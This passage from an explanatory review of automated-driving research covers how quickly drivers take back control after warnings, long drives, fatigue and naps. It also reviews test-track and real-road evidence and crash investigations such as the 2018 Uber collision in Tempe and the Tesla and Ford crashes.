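The curve is also a sketch without numbers. Liang's team calls for experiments that vary the budget from very short to excessively long, and for a single score that combines safety and comfort. The budgets recommended in the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers tested different situations and partly because they judged success differently.

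### Better alarms

A visual signal can convey a lot of information, but *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that it works less well when the driver's eyes are already occupied by another task. Sound and vibration avoid that problem. In Zhang's meta-analysis, drivers took over an average of 1.41 seconds faster with either one than with a purely visual alarm, though these comparisons rest on five or fewer studies.

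The advantage was much smaller in an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), one of those in Liang's review. People watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alarm, 2.23 to a sound and 2.18 to a vibration. Combining the visual alarm with vibration cut the time to 1.88 seconds, and adding sound did not measurably shorten it further (1.95 seconds). The best combination was about half a second faster than the visual alarm alone, which is 18 metres of travel at 120 km/h.

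More informative alarms may help drivers choose what to do. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites earlier work in which drivers took over faster when the alarm indicated the required action, and understood the situation better when it described the hazard. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* reports that drivers took over faster and better when the sound came from a particular direction. Drivers also found the takeover less demanding when the sound pointed towards the free lane than when it pointed towards the hazard.

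Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that directional alarms had almost no effect on average takeover time. Participants in the directional-sound experiment used a Level 2 system with their hands on the wheel, so they could act on the information at once. A Level 3 driver with a tablet in her lap has to put it down first, whichever side the sound comes from. Directional alarms might still improve the manoeuvre that follows, but Zhang's team did not analyse it.

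Adding a smell to the takeover beep has not produced a clear benefit. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), participants spent 20 monotonous minutes in automated mode, then approached a stationary vehicle at 90 km/h. An experimenter released peppermint scent either with the beep or three seconds before it.

| Alarm | Mean takeover time | Collisions | Largest sideways movement (mean) |
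|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.78 s | 6 of 12 | 0.57 m |
| Scent with the beep | 3.18 s | 7 of 13 | 1.58 m |
| Scent three seconds earlier | 2.12 s | 3 of 8 | 1.73 m |

The group given the early scent was faster, but only two of the eight people in it reported noticing any scent, so the scent can hardly explain the difference. Technical faults also left just 33 usable trials from 18 people, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that any of the three alarms is better. The collision rates show that a driver who responds within two or three seconds may still hit the obstacle.

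### Staged warnings and adaptive budgets

Staged warnings give the driver something to do before the takeover becomes urgent. Designers can also present the information in stages. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (2026) compared two displays projected onto the driver's view of the road. One showed the request, its reason and the recommended action together, while the other showed the request first and added the reason and action later. People looked at the staged display less often, but it contained less to look at for part of the time. They watched recorded video and never had to steer, so the result cannot show whether staging improves driving.

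An adaptive budget would give more warning to a driver whom the car expects to be slow. In the Delft experiment, people who took longer to respond also said they wanted more time. Liang and colleagues summarised the preferences of groups with different takeover times as a straight line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A group with a median takeover time of 2 seconds would need about 7.9 seconds of warning, and a group with a median of 6 seconds would need 11.3. The line never gives a slower driver less warning than a faster one, unlike the two-part rule the same team proposed for cars.

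The two-part rule matched drivers' stated preferences modestly better than a fixed seven-second budget, with an average error 13 per cent smaller, but nobody in the experiment drove with an adjusted budget. Using the rule also requires knowing the takeover time before the request. The experimenters could use the time they had just measured, but a car would have to predict it from the driver's posture, gaze and surroundings, and prediction errors would use up part of the buffer.

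It is also uncertain whether drivers who respond slowly need a larger buffer. Liang's 2026 review suggests that they do, because situations that slow a driver's response often also require a more difficult manoeuvre. In the 2025 experiment, the slower drivers preferred a slightly smaller buffer, but every driver made the same single lane change, whereas the review compares experiments with different hazards. A sensible system would probably set the buffer according to the manoeuvre and account for the driver's response speed separately.

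### What the simulator leaves out

An average takeover time can leave out drivers who never take over. Suppose 19 of 20 participants take over after three seconds and the last never responds. If the researchers leave out the missing response, they report a mean of three seconds, although 5 per cent of the drivers failed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites Eriksson and Stanton's argument that researchers should report the full distribution. Even the full distribution would not reveal very rare failures, because an experiment with 60 people cannot measure something that happens once in 10,000 requests. Zhang and colleagues say that they cannot estimate crash risk or a general safe time budget from their own data.

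Simulated driving also changes people's motives. Nobody can get hurt, so a participant may finish a sentence or a move in a game before responding. But participants also know they are in an experiment, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and they can guess that something will soon happen. In Delft it happened within a minute. The lack of danger probably slows takeovers and the expectation speeds them up, so simulator results alone cannot show whether real drivers would need more time or less. Tests on real roads can help answer that question.

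The alarms in these experiments are often unrealistically reliable. Kuehn and colleagues told their participants that the car would recognise every situation it could not handle, and it did so without a single false alarm. A driver whose car has already given two false alarms may look for the reason for the next one before putting the tablet down.

Zhang's team expects the direction of the effects to carry over to real roads better than their size in seconds. Holding a phone should slow real drivers too, though not necessarily by 1.3 seconds. The findings are even less certain for lorries, since nearly all the experiments simulated cars. A loaded lorry needs more distance to stop and a larger gap to change lanes, so its driver may need an earlier warning even if they react as quickly as a car driver.

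## Experiments with long drives, fatigue and sleep

Most takeover experiments end within minutes, but automation appeals most on journeys that last for hours. On these journeys drivers may grow tired, and in a Level 4 car they may go to sleep. Several research teams have run longer simulator drives to test whether people then take over more slowly or drive worse. None kept anyone in automated mode for more than an hour at a time, which is still short compared with an overnight lorry journey.

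### Does an hour of automated driving slow people down?

The clearest evidence that long automated drives impair takeover comes from *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019). Thirty people watched a film of their choice in a moving simulator while the car drove for ten minutes, then an hour, then another ten minutes. Each period ended with a takeover request. After the hour, people reacted more slowly, swerved more sharply and were drowsier than after a short period. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the delay, because the long drive came second, when practice should already have made them quicker. Bourrelly's team recommends several short automated periods instead of one long one.

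*Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024) found a less consistent effect. The study divided 51 students into four groups, who watched the film *Aquaman* for 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes while the car drove itself at 113 km/h. The vehicle ahead then braked hard, the car issued a takeover request, and the driver had 8.3 seconds to avoid a collision. After a ten-minute break, everyone repeated the drive.

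On the first drive, the average takeover time rose with each step in duration, from 3.21 seconds after 5 minutes to 4.51 seconds after an hour. With only 12 or 13 people in each group, chance could explain the differences. The gap was clearer when the team merged the groups into two, averaging 3.35 seconds after drives of less than half an hour and 4.33 seconds after longer ones. Because they chose this comparison after seeing the trend, it is weaker evidence than a planned test. On the second drive, the gap shrank to about half a second, which chance could again explain.

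These averages leave out the drivers who crashed. The crash rates for the four groups work out to 4 crashes in 52 shorter drives (5 or 15 minutes) and 10 in 50 longer ones (45 minutes or an hour). But seven of those ten were in the 45-minute group, and people crashed about as often after an hour as after 5 minutes. Nobody in the 15-minute group crashed. Drowsiness rose steadily with time, so if it had caused the crashes, the hour-long drives should have had the highest crash rate.

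*Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), from the Technical University of Munich, describes an experiment with 60-minute automated drives. The researchers encouraged fatigue in one version, and in the other they encouraged people to stay alert with activities they chose themselves. A quarter of the people in the fatigue version showed strong signs of fatigue at some point or fell asleep, but takeovers were no worse than in the alert version.

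In another simulator experiment, 73 people spent 50 minutes either answering a lively quiz or doing a dull monitoring task. Those who did the monitoring task took over less well.

| Experiment | Time in automated mode | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourrelly and colleagues | 10 or 60 minutes | Film of the person's choice | Slower and sharper after the hour |
| Portron and colleagues | 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes | Same film for everyone | About a second slower after more than 30 minutes, on the first drive only |
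| Munich experiment | 60 minutes | Tiring or alerting conditions | More fatigue, but no worse takeover |
| Quiz experiment | 50 minutes | Quiz or monitoring | Worse takeover after monitoring |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Only Bourrelly's and Portron's teams compared long drives with short ones. In Munich, everyone had spent an hour in automated mode, so the experiment can't show whether an hour is worse than ten minutes. Signs of fatigue there appeared mostly after 20 to 40 minutes, but the takeover request came after 60, so some of the people who had nodded off may have been wide awake again by then.

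The time budget affects whether a delay does harm. After the longer drives, the average driver in Portron's experiment still had about 4 of the 8.3 seconds left. With a five-second budget, that driver would have had less than a second left, unless the urgency had prompted a faster response. Portron and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2017), in which 20 minutes of automated driving delayed the response but did not affect acceleration or the margin to the obstacle.

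Repeating the drive also hides the effect. On their second drive, Portron's participants completed the swerve sooner and braked less hard. They were also expecting emergencies, because they had practised beforehand with warnings of about 3 and 5 seconds. A car owner who gets her first takeover request in months, an hour into a film, is more like a participant on the first drive. For drivers like her, designers should probably allow about an extra second on average, and more for the slowest.

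### Watching the road with nothing else to do

Drivers who supervise a Level 2 system can't watch a film to stay awake. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they saw. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, so they had not simply relaxed. The result fits Bainbridge's point that attention to an uneventful display fails after about half an hour.

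Supervising also makes people sleepier than driving does. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested 59 people who had kept to their usual sleep of about six hours a night. Each person drove a simulated car for about 48 minutes and supervised an automated one for the same time, with their hands on the wheel. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which mark the passage from waking to sleep. In the first of three experiments, people averaged 14.5 of these while supervising and 5.0 while driving. In a repeat with different people, the averages were 6.9 and 0.8.

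After each drive, participants took a five-minute reaction test. Most were slower after supervising, and 36 per cent slowed by at least 15 milliseconds, which Flynn-Evans and colleagues equate to the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per litre. A car at 130 km/h covers only about half a metre in 15 milliseconds, so the lapses, responses that took more than half a second, are more worrying. In the repeat experiment, people had 1.7 lapses per test after supervising, compared with 0.6 after driving. A third group, who listened to music of their choice, had no extra lapses after supervising, but they still felt sleepier and had more slow eye movements.

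In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave people a 50-minute automated drive with no other task. Eighty per cent experienced signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. They were more fatigued than after driving by hand or when they did a memory task in automated mode. Psychologists call tiredness from having too little to do "passive fatigue". Wang and colleagues deliberately created the conditions for it in their scent experiment by giving people no task besides monitoring the road.

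Together, these experiments are strong evidence against any design that relies on a person to watch an uneventful road for an hour. Level 2 cars on long motorway trips and test vehicles whose safety drivers work long shifts both rely on this. A Level 3 user who only looks out of the window is likely to get just as sleepy.

### The German insurers' 15-minute limit

UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, gives the most specific advice on how long a Level 3 drive should last. Its first experiment with the Technical University of Braunschweig produced the results on tablet games. In the second, reported in *Tiredness and level 3*, participants had no tablets and nothing else to do.

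Sixty people aged 18 to 87 took part, in four groups of 15. Half had slept about five hours the night before and drove in the evening, as if going home after work. The rest had slept nearly eight hours and drove during the day. Within each half, one group had a Level 3 system and the other drove by hand. Trained assessors watched each driver's face through an infrared camera and rated tiredness every five minutes, based on signs such as yawning and long blinks. The table gives the approximate time until half of each group was moderately tired, a stage at which people close their eyes for up to a second or stare without blinking.

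| Sleep the night before | Automated driving | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Nearly 8 hours | 35 minutes | Few signs after an hour |

Some participants using automation closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. UDV concluded that a Level 3 drive without any other activity should not exceed 15 minutes, because tiredness had risen significantly between the ratings at 10 and 15 minutes. This limit is cautious, given that rested drivers typically took 35 minutes to become moderately tired. It covers only people who have nothing else to do; if it applied to everyone, Level 3 would be almost useless on a long trip. UDV suggests giving idle drivers a task that the vehicle controls, which the car could presumably switch off when it issues a takeover request.

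The takeover request in this experiment came as heavy rain began, and five seconds later the vehicle ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Within 3 to 4 seconds, 90 per cent of the tired drivers using automation had their hands and feet in place, and within 6 to 7 seconds 90 per cent had switched the system off. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 per cent to check a mirror and the speedometer. Tired drivers with nothing in their hands needed about as long as alert drivers absorbed in a tablet game. UDV recommends 12 to 15 seconds of warning, which it considers enough for most drivers after more than 30 minutes of automated driving, or after more than 15 minutes if they are short of sleep.

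Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) report in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, a journal article on the same experiment, that sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch the automation off, while rested drivers took 2.4 seconds after a long drive. The delay was confined to about 30 per cent of the sleep-deprived drivers, which the average alone would not show.

Once they had control, the tired drivers coped with the braking vehicle about as well as people who had driven by hand all along. They were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake, perhaps out of caution or because they had not yet worked out what was in the next lane. The researchers had aimed for the tiredness of an evening drive home after a short night, not extreme exhaustion. UDV warns that shift workers and lorry drivers, who often lose sleep over several days, may tire sooner and respond more slowly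 than anyone in the experiment.

### Waking a sleeping driver

A Level 4 car could let its owner sleep on the motorway and wake her before the exit. She would then have sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and slow thinking that can last up to half an hour. She may also have to raise the seat and find her glasses.

In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) confirmed from brain recordings that 31 people were asleep in a simulator, then had them take control 15 seconds after waking. They made more driving errors than when they were alert. Their lane keeping was very poor for the first three minutes and then recovered quickly, but they held their speed less steadily for at least ten minutes. An earlier experiment by Wörle's team gave people more time to take over. According to *Resync* (2021), it found that reactions were about 3 seconds slower after sleep and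 that 60 seconds should be enough for the takeover.

Sixty seconds may be enough time to resume control but not to drive well. If grogginess wears off at the same rate in both cases, a driver who resumes control one minute after waking will keep her lane poorly for about two more minutes. It would be safer for the car to keep driving during that time.

As a rule of thumb, airlines let pilots nap in the cockpit for up to 40 minutes, a limit meant to keep them out of deep sleep. *Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether limiting naps would also work in cars. The team invited 24 people to sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a simulator and then asked them to drive through a town. Longer naps led to longer takeover times but not to more driving errors. Errors increased with the share of deep sleep, and also when people woke from deep sleep or from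 the stable sleep that precedes it. The team concluded that the car should track sleep stages, since a 40-minute alarm can still wake people from deep or stable sleep.

There is little evidence on deep sleep. According to the same team's *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), only three of the awakenings were from deep sleep, while 34 were from stable sleep. The participants had slept for only about four hours the night before, so rested people may do better. In a simulator experiment with 13 people who had slept normally, naps of 20 minutes or up to an hour had no clear effect on lane keeping or speed on a quiet motorway. However, an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, and some of the sleepers woke before the alarm.

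Takeover time is a poor guide to whether someone is properly awake. Tomzig and colleagues gave people 30 seconds to take over, and the average time was 16.4 seconds across all drives, including those in which the person was already awake. People took clearly longer after light sleep but not after stable or deep sleep. The deeper sleepers then made more errors, so a car that checked only how promptly they pressed the button would have wrongly classed them as fit to drive. Their brain activity still resembled sleep, while their hearts beat about 10 times a minute faster than those of people who had been awake. The researchers suspect that the deeper sleepers were stressed and hurried.

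Aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. In 2011 the first officer of an Air Canada flight resumed work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators named sleep inertia as the main cause.

*From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) measured how long drivers take to resume control after a nap when nobody hurries them. In 33 simulator drives with nine people at the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB, the time from the alarm to manual driving averaged 1.5 minutes, and the longest was about 3.5 minutes. People without a deadline may take longer than they need, so these times do not establish the minimum time needed for a safe takeover. But nine people are too few to show how long the slowest car owners would take.

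The distances are long at motorway speed. The lorry in the table travels at 80 km/h.

| Time | Where the figure comes from | Car at 130 km/h | Lorry at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 s | Warning for tired drivers (UDV) | 430 to 540 m | 270 to 330 m |
| 60 s | Takeover after sleep (Wörle's earlier experiment) | 2.2 km | 1.3 km |
| 1.5 min | Average after a nap without time pressure (Diederichs and colleagues) | 3.3 km | 2.0 km |
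| 3.5 min | Slowest in the same test | 7.6 km | 4.7 km |

While a sleeping driver wakes and takes over, the car travels far beyond the range of its sensors, so the driver can take over only at places known in advance, such as the exit. If a sensor fails or a storm breaks, the car has to continue or make a safe stop by itself.

### How many people want to sleep

*The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving* (2026) surveyed 280 people, and about 42 per cent said they would sleep during an automated drive if they could. Half of the sample imagined a 40-minute commute and the other half a six-hour overnight trip to a holiday destination. Those who would sleep on the commute expected to nap for 24 minutes on average. For the overnight trip the average was 129 minutes, though half of them expected an hour or less. A nap on the commute would usually be too short for deep sleep, which typically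 begins about 30 minutes after a person falls asleep, but it could easily include the stable sleep after which Tomzig's participants made more errors.

Many respondents wanted the car to wake them before the automated part of the trip ended. On average they asked for 7.7 minutes' notice, or almost 17 kilometres at 130 km/h. That notice is more than twice the longest in the Fraunhofer test, and would give most people time to get past the worst of the poor lane keeping that Wörle's team measured. But half asked for 5 minutes or less, and some for only one. A manufacturer that let owners choose the alarm time would need to set a minimum.

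Respondents also expected to need an average of about 7 minutes after waking on the commute, and 11 on the holiday trip, before they were fit to drive. These are guesses about an imaginary car, and nearly half of the respondents never sleep in cars. But the answers suggest that customers would accept several minutes' notice, which is useful because the driving experiments also suggest that people need that long.

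### What a designer can assume after a long drive

Designers can't assume that a driver is still watching the road after half an hour with nothing to do, and after an hour they can't safely assume that she is awake. If the car has checked that she is awake, designers can reasonably expect her to take over, but a warning of 12 to 15 seconds is better than one of 10. A film or a game on a fixed screen should help keep her awake without giving her a device to hold. If she has slept, the car should not rely on her to drive for several minutes after the alarm.

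All this depends on detecting which state the driver is in. *A Model of Driver Readiness After Sleep* (Hild, Lerch and Diederichs, 2026) proposes that cars distinguish four states: ready to drive, relaxing, sleeping, and affected by sleep inertia. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, Fraunhofer researchers found that a driver resting with closed eyes was ready after about 10 seconds, while a sleeping driver needed at least two minutes. The same article reports that today's cars cannot reliably tell the two apart. Fraunhofer IOSB's *SALSA*, a research project on cars and lorries that runs until June 2027, aims to train software to do so. Until such software works, cars have to treat any driver with closed eyes as asleep.

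Researchers can only extrapolate a driver's state after three or four hours. She might keep getting slower or alternate between drowsiness and alertness, as the Munich participants seem to have done. A cautious designer would have the car check her state throughout the drive and make sure it can stop safely if she doesn't respond.

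## Test tracks, public roads and crash investigations

Evidence from real vehicles is scarcer than evidence from simulators. Most of the real-vehicle takeover times come from professional test drivers, and only a few experiments have tested other drivers on a track. Crash investigations describe cases in which the person did not take over at all.

### How fast test drivers take over

Companies that test automated cars on California's public roads must report disengagements to the state. According to VentureBeat, a disengagement occurs when the automation switches off because it has failed, or when the test driver has to take control immediately for safety. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that the early reports also had to include how long the driver took to respond.

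In 2019, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed the California data for 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues cite their figures for 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang's team calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds found in the mostly simulated experiments. The average is near the bottom of the range because most of the takeovers came from the manufacturers with shorter times.

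Owners of Level 3 cars will be slower than this because they have none of a safety driver's advantages. A safety driver is paid to watch the road and usually keeps both hands near the wheel. She knows where the system tends to fail and may take over several times in a shift. She often sees the problem developing, so she has done much of the thinking before timing starts.

The records are also uneven. *Autonomous Vehicles* notes that only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times in the first year's reports. Other companies gave upper limits such as "less than one second", or nothing. The figures are best read as a lower limit on the times designers can expect from the public.

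### An experiment with real cones

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested 17 Volvo employees on a track near Gothenburg, none of whom worked on automated driving or as test drivers. They sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself in slow traffic while an experimenter in the back seat steered it with a second wheel. The researchers told participants that the experimenter was a safety driver.

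During the automated phases, participants played a game on a tablet fixed to the dashboard while their car followed another at up to 70 km/h. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, they heard a tone, felt the seat belt tighten and saw a message that the autopilot was ending. They had six seconds to press two steering-wheel buttons and hold them for 0.6 seconds. Five to seven seconds after the takeover request, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a row of cones that imitated roadworks. For comparison, each participant also drove through the cones without having used automation.

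| | Driving by hand | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to switch automation off | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Failed first attempts | – | 0 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Time left before the cones when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Mean top speed near the cones | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |

People took about half a second longer after the longer phase, mainly because four of them released the buttons too soon and had to try again. Without those four, the average was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore attribute the delay to the buttons rather than to fatigue. A control that responds to steering or braking might have avoided the problem.

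Everyone got through the cones without crashing. People began steering slightly earlier after automation than after driving manually throughout, and they also drove a little faster and cornered somewhat harder. The researchers found no clear difference in driving between the shorter and longer phases.

Earlier simulator studies had found larger after-effects, including late steering, but the difference may be due to warning time and practice rather than the real car. In many simulator experiments, the hazard appears with the takeover request. Here, drivers had several seconds to get their hands on the wheel before there was anything to avoid, and they had already practised with the cones. The comparison supports warning drivers before the hazard appears. It doesn't contradict the simulator results for hour-long drives, because the longest automated phase here lasted only 14 minutes.

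Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment on public roads in which every driver resumed control safely and drove steadily again within five seconds. No hazard followed the takeover requests, so the situation resembled a planned handover before a motorway exit.

### What people do in their own cars

Researchers can also watch people use Level 2 systems on ordinary trips, often with cameras in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, reviews such studies in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Across several manufacturers' systems, people handled phones and in-car screens more with the automation on than when driving by hand, and their glances away from the road were longer on average. The most recent of these studies is from 2025.

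Drivers may choose easy stretches of road both for using the automation and for using their phones, which could explain part of the difference. In a 2024 study cited by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW models with and without Level 2 systems. Cars with Level 2 did not crash less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The institute concluded that Level 2 is a convenience rather than a safety feature, although the cars dated from 2013 to 2019 and newer systems may do better.

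There is much less evidence for Level 3, because manufacturers have sold few of the cars. Observations of Level 2 drivers are an imperfect substitute, because they are not supposed to look away from the road.

### Why Google gave up on the handover

In 2012, before any of these cars were on sale, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, for use on their commute. The employees promised to watch the road throughout and knew that cameras were filming them, but Google found that they soon trusted the system too much. One man turned round at about 105 km/h to look for his laptop on the back seat because his phone needed charging. Other footage showed people putting on make-up and falling asleep.

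Google had been considering a motorway feature that would return control to the driver when necessary. After the trial it decided to build cars that never needed a driver to take over, and in 2014 it presented a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. The project later became Waymo, whose head, John Krafcik, explained in 2017 that people who had stopped paying attention had also lost track of their surroundings and could not easily take over.

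Google never published a count of how many employees behaved this way, so the trial is only anecdotal evidence. It is still telling, because employees did this despite having made a promise and knowing they were on camera. Later experiments on sleepiness during supervision are consistent with it.

### The "false summit" and the case for gradual improvement

Waymo still argues against gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) called this approach a "false summit". Waymo says human supervisors resolve difficult situations before anyone learns how the system would have handled them, so engineers discover its weaknesses only when nobody is in the car to help.

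Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reads the passage as an attack on Tesla, which sells a supervised system called Full Self-Driving. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt favour a company with years of driverless experience.

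Supporters of the gradual route expect supervised cars to pay for driverless ones. The industry newsletter Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber* reports that Tesla's supervised system had 1.48 million subscriptions by mid-2026, 56 per cent more than a year earlier, and suggests that profits from these systems could speed up the development of Level 4. A larger fleet also meets rare situations sooner, and each time a driver intervenes, engineers get an example of something to fix. Waymo's objection is weaker against a company that replays those moments in simulation to see what the car would have done next, though the simulation can be wrong.

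Even if the gradual route eventually produces a driverless car, the supervised stage may be dangerous on the way. The number of crashes depends on how often the system fails and how often the driver misses the failure:

crashes per kilometre = failures per kilometre × share of failures the driver misses

Suppose a system fails every 1,000 kilometres and drivers miss one failure in 1,000, causing one crash per million kilometres. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable but drivers relax and miss one failure in 50, there is a crash every 500,000 kilometres, twice the original rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly attention declines as a system improves, but they illustrate why a company cannot assume that every improvement makes a supervised car safer. Waymo's driverless service avoids this problem by not relying on a driver, but its system must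 cope with every failure by itself.

### The Level 3 cars that reached customers

In March 2021, Honda became the first company to supply customers with a Level 3 car. It leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system that worked only in motorway congestion, at up to 50 km/h. Honda has since stopped making the Legend.

Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, an option on its S-Class and EQS saloons. The system initially drove at up to 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic. In 2025 Mercedes raised the limit to 95 km/h if the car was following another vehicle in the right-hand lane. A version offered in California and Nevada worked at up to 64 km/h. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026, after weak demand for the expensive option.

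BMW introduced its system in the 7 Series in Germany in 2024, also for speeds up to 60 km/h, and allowed drivers to use it in the dark. Press reports in early 2026 said that BMW would drop it from the revised model. Other manufacturers still plan such systems. Ford's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road is due in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

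At 60 km/h behind other traffic, a car can stop within a few dozen metres if its driver doesn't respond, so even a perfect safety record at that speed would be weak evidence about takeovers at 130 km/h. The best-documented failures involve vehicles whose drivers were supposed to watch the road all the time.

### Tempe, March 2018: a test car and its safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The timeline below combines details from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

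| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | Kept changing her classification, and discarded her earlier movements each time |
| 1.5 s | Planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object |
| 1.2 s | Identified a bicycle on a collision course and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert as the car began to slow gently |

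The system detected an object more than five seconds before impact but could not predict the woman's path. Its software did not allow for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crossing. When the system recognised the emergency, it did not brake hard, because Uber had disabled emergency manoeuvres to prevent erratic driving. The software delayed its response for a second while it checked whether the danger was real. The safety driver grabbed the wheel just before the impact, too late to steer away.

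The operator of the Uber test car told the NTSB soon after the crash that she had been monitoring the car's display and had not been using either of her phones. Investigators later found that she had been watching a video on a mobile device (Fortune, 2019). Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, while its competitor Cruise kept two. A second person could have monitored the display while the first watched the road, and each would have noticed if the other stopped working.

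The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers too little and not doing enough about the complacency that automation encourages. Fortune notes that the test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

Uber then changed its software and told the board that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Nobody can check that claim against the real event, but it suggests that the car's sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash. The board asked the federal vehicle-safety regulator to require a safety assessment from companies that test such cars on public roads, a recommendation quoted in a letter from NHTSA (2020). Uber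 sold the test unit in 2020, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Mountain View, March 2018: a car that steered out of its lane

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier at a motorway junction in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, set to 75 mph (121 km/h), but for a while the car followed a slower vehicle at about 105 km/h.

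About seven seconds before the crash, Autopilot began steering the car left, out of its lane and into the paved triangle that separates two diverging roads. About three seconds later, the car was no longer following the vehicle ahead, so Autopilot began to accelerate towards the set speed, and the car reached about 114 km/h. Autopilot didn't detect the barrier, brake or warn the driver. For the last six seconds, the car registered no hands on the wheel, and the driver didn't steer or brake.

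The driver had been playing a game on his phone, according to the NTSB's 2026 report. The board's original 2020 report blamed the crash on the limits of Autopilot, which had steered the car out of its lane, and on the driver's distraction and excessive trust in the system. It also called Tesla's method of monitoring drivers ineffective. The car treated small forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, but a driver can apply them without looking up.

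The system issued no takeover request, so the driver had to notice for himself that the car was leaving its lane after keeping to it for almost 19 minutes. The board had already asked six manufacturers to find a better check of driver attention than steering force, and it repeated the request after this crash. By 2026 it had rated five of the six responses acceptable. Tesla began using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021, and in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings.

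### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: a camera that watched the driver

Ford's BlueCruise, another Level 2 system, had the camera that the Tesla lacked. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways and warns them if they look away from the road for more than five seconds. Two fatal crashes within nine days showed how drivers could stop paying attention without setting off that warning.

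On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that was standing in its lane. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though its driver was heavily drunk. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The system warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. The camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

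| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second out of five, but each glance restarted the five-second timer, so the system classified him as attentive throughout. After the crash, which killed the Honda's driver, he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

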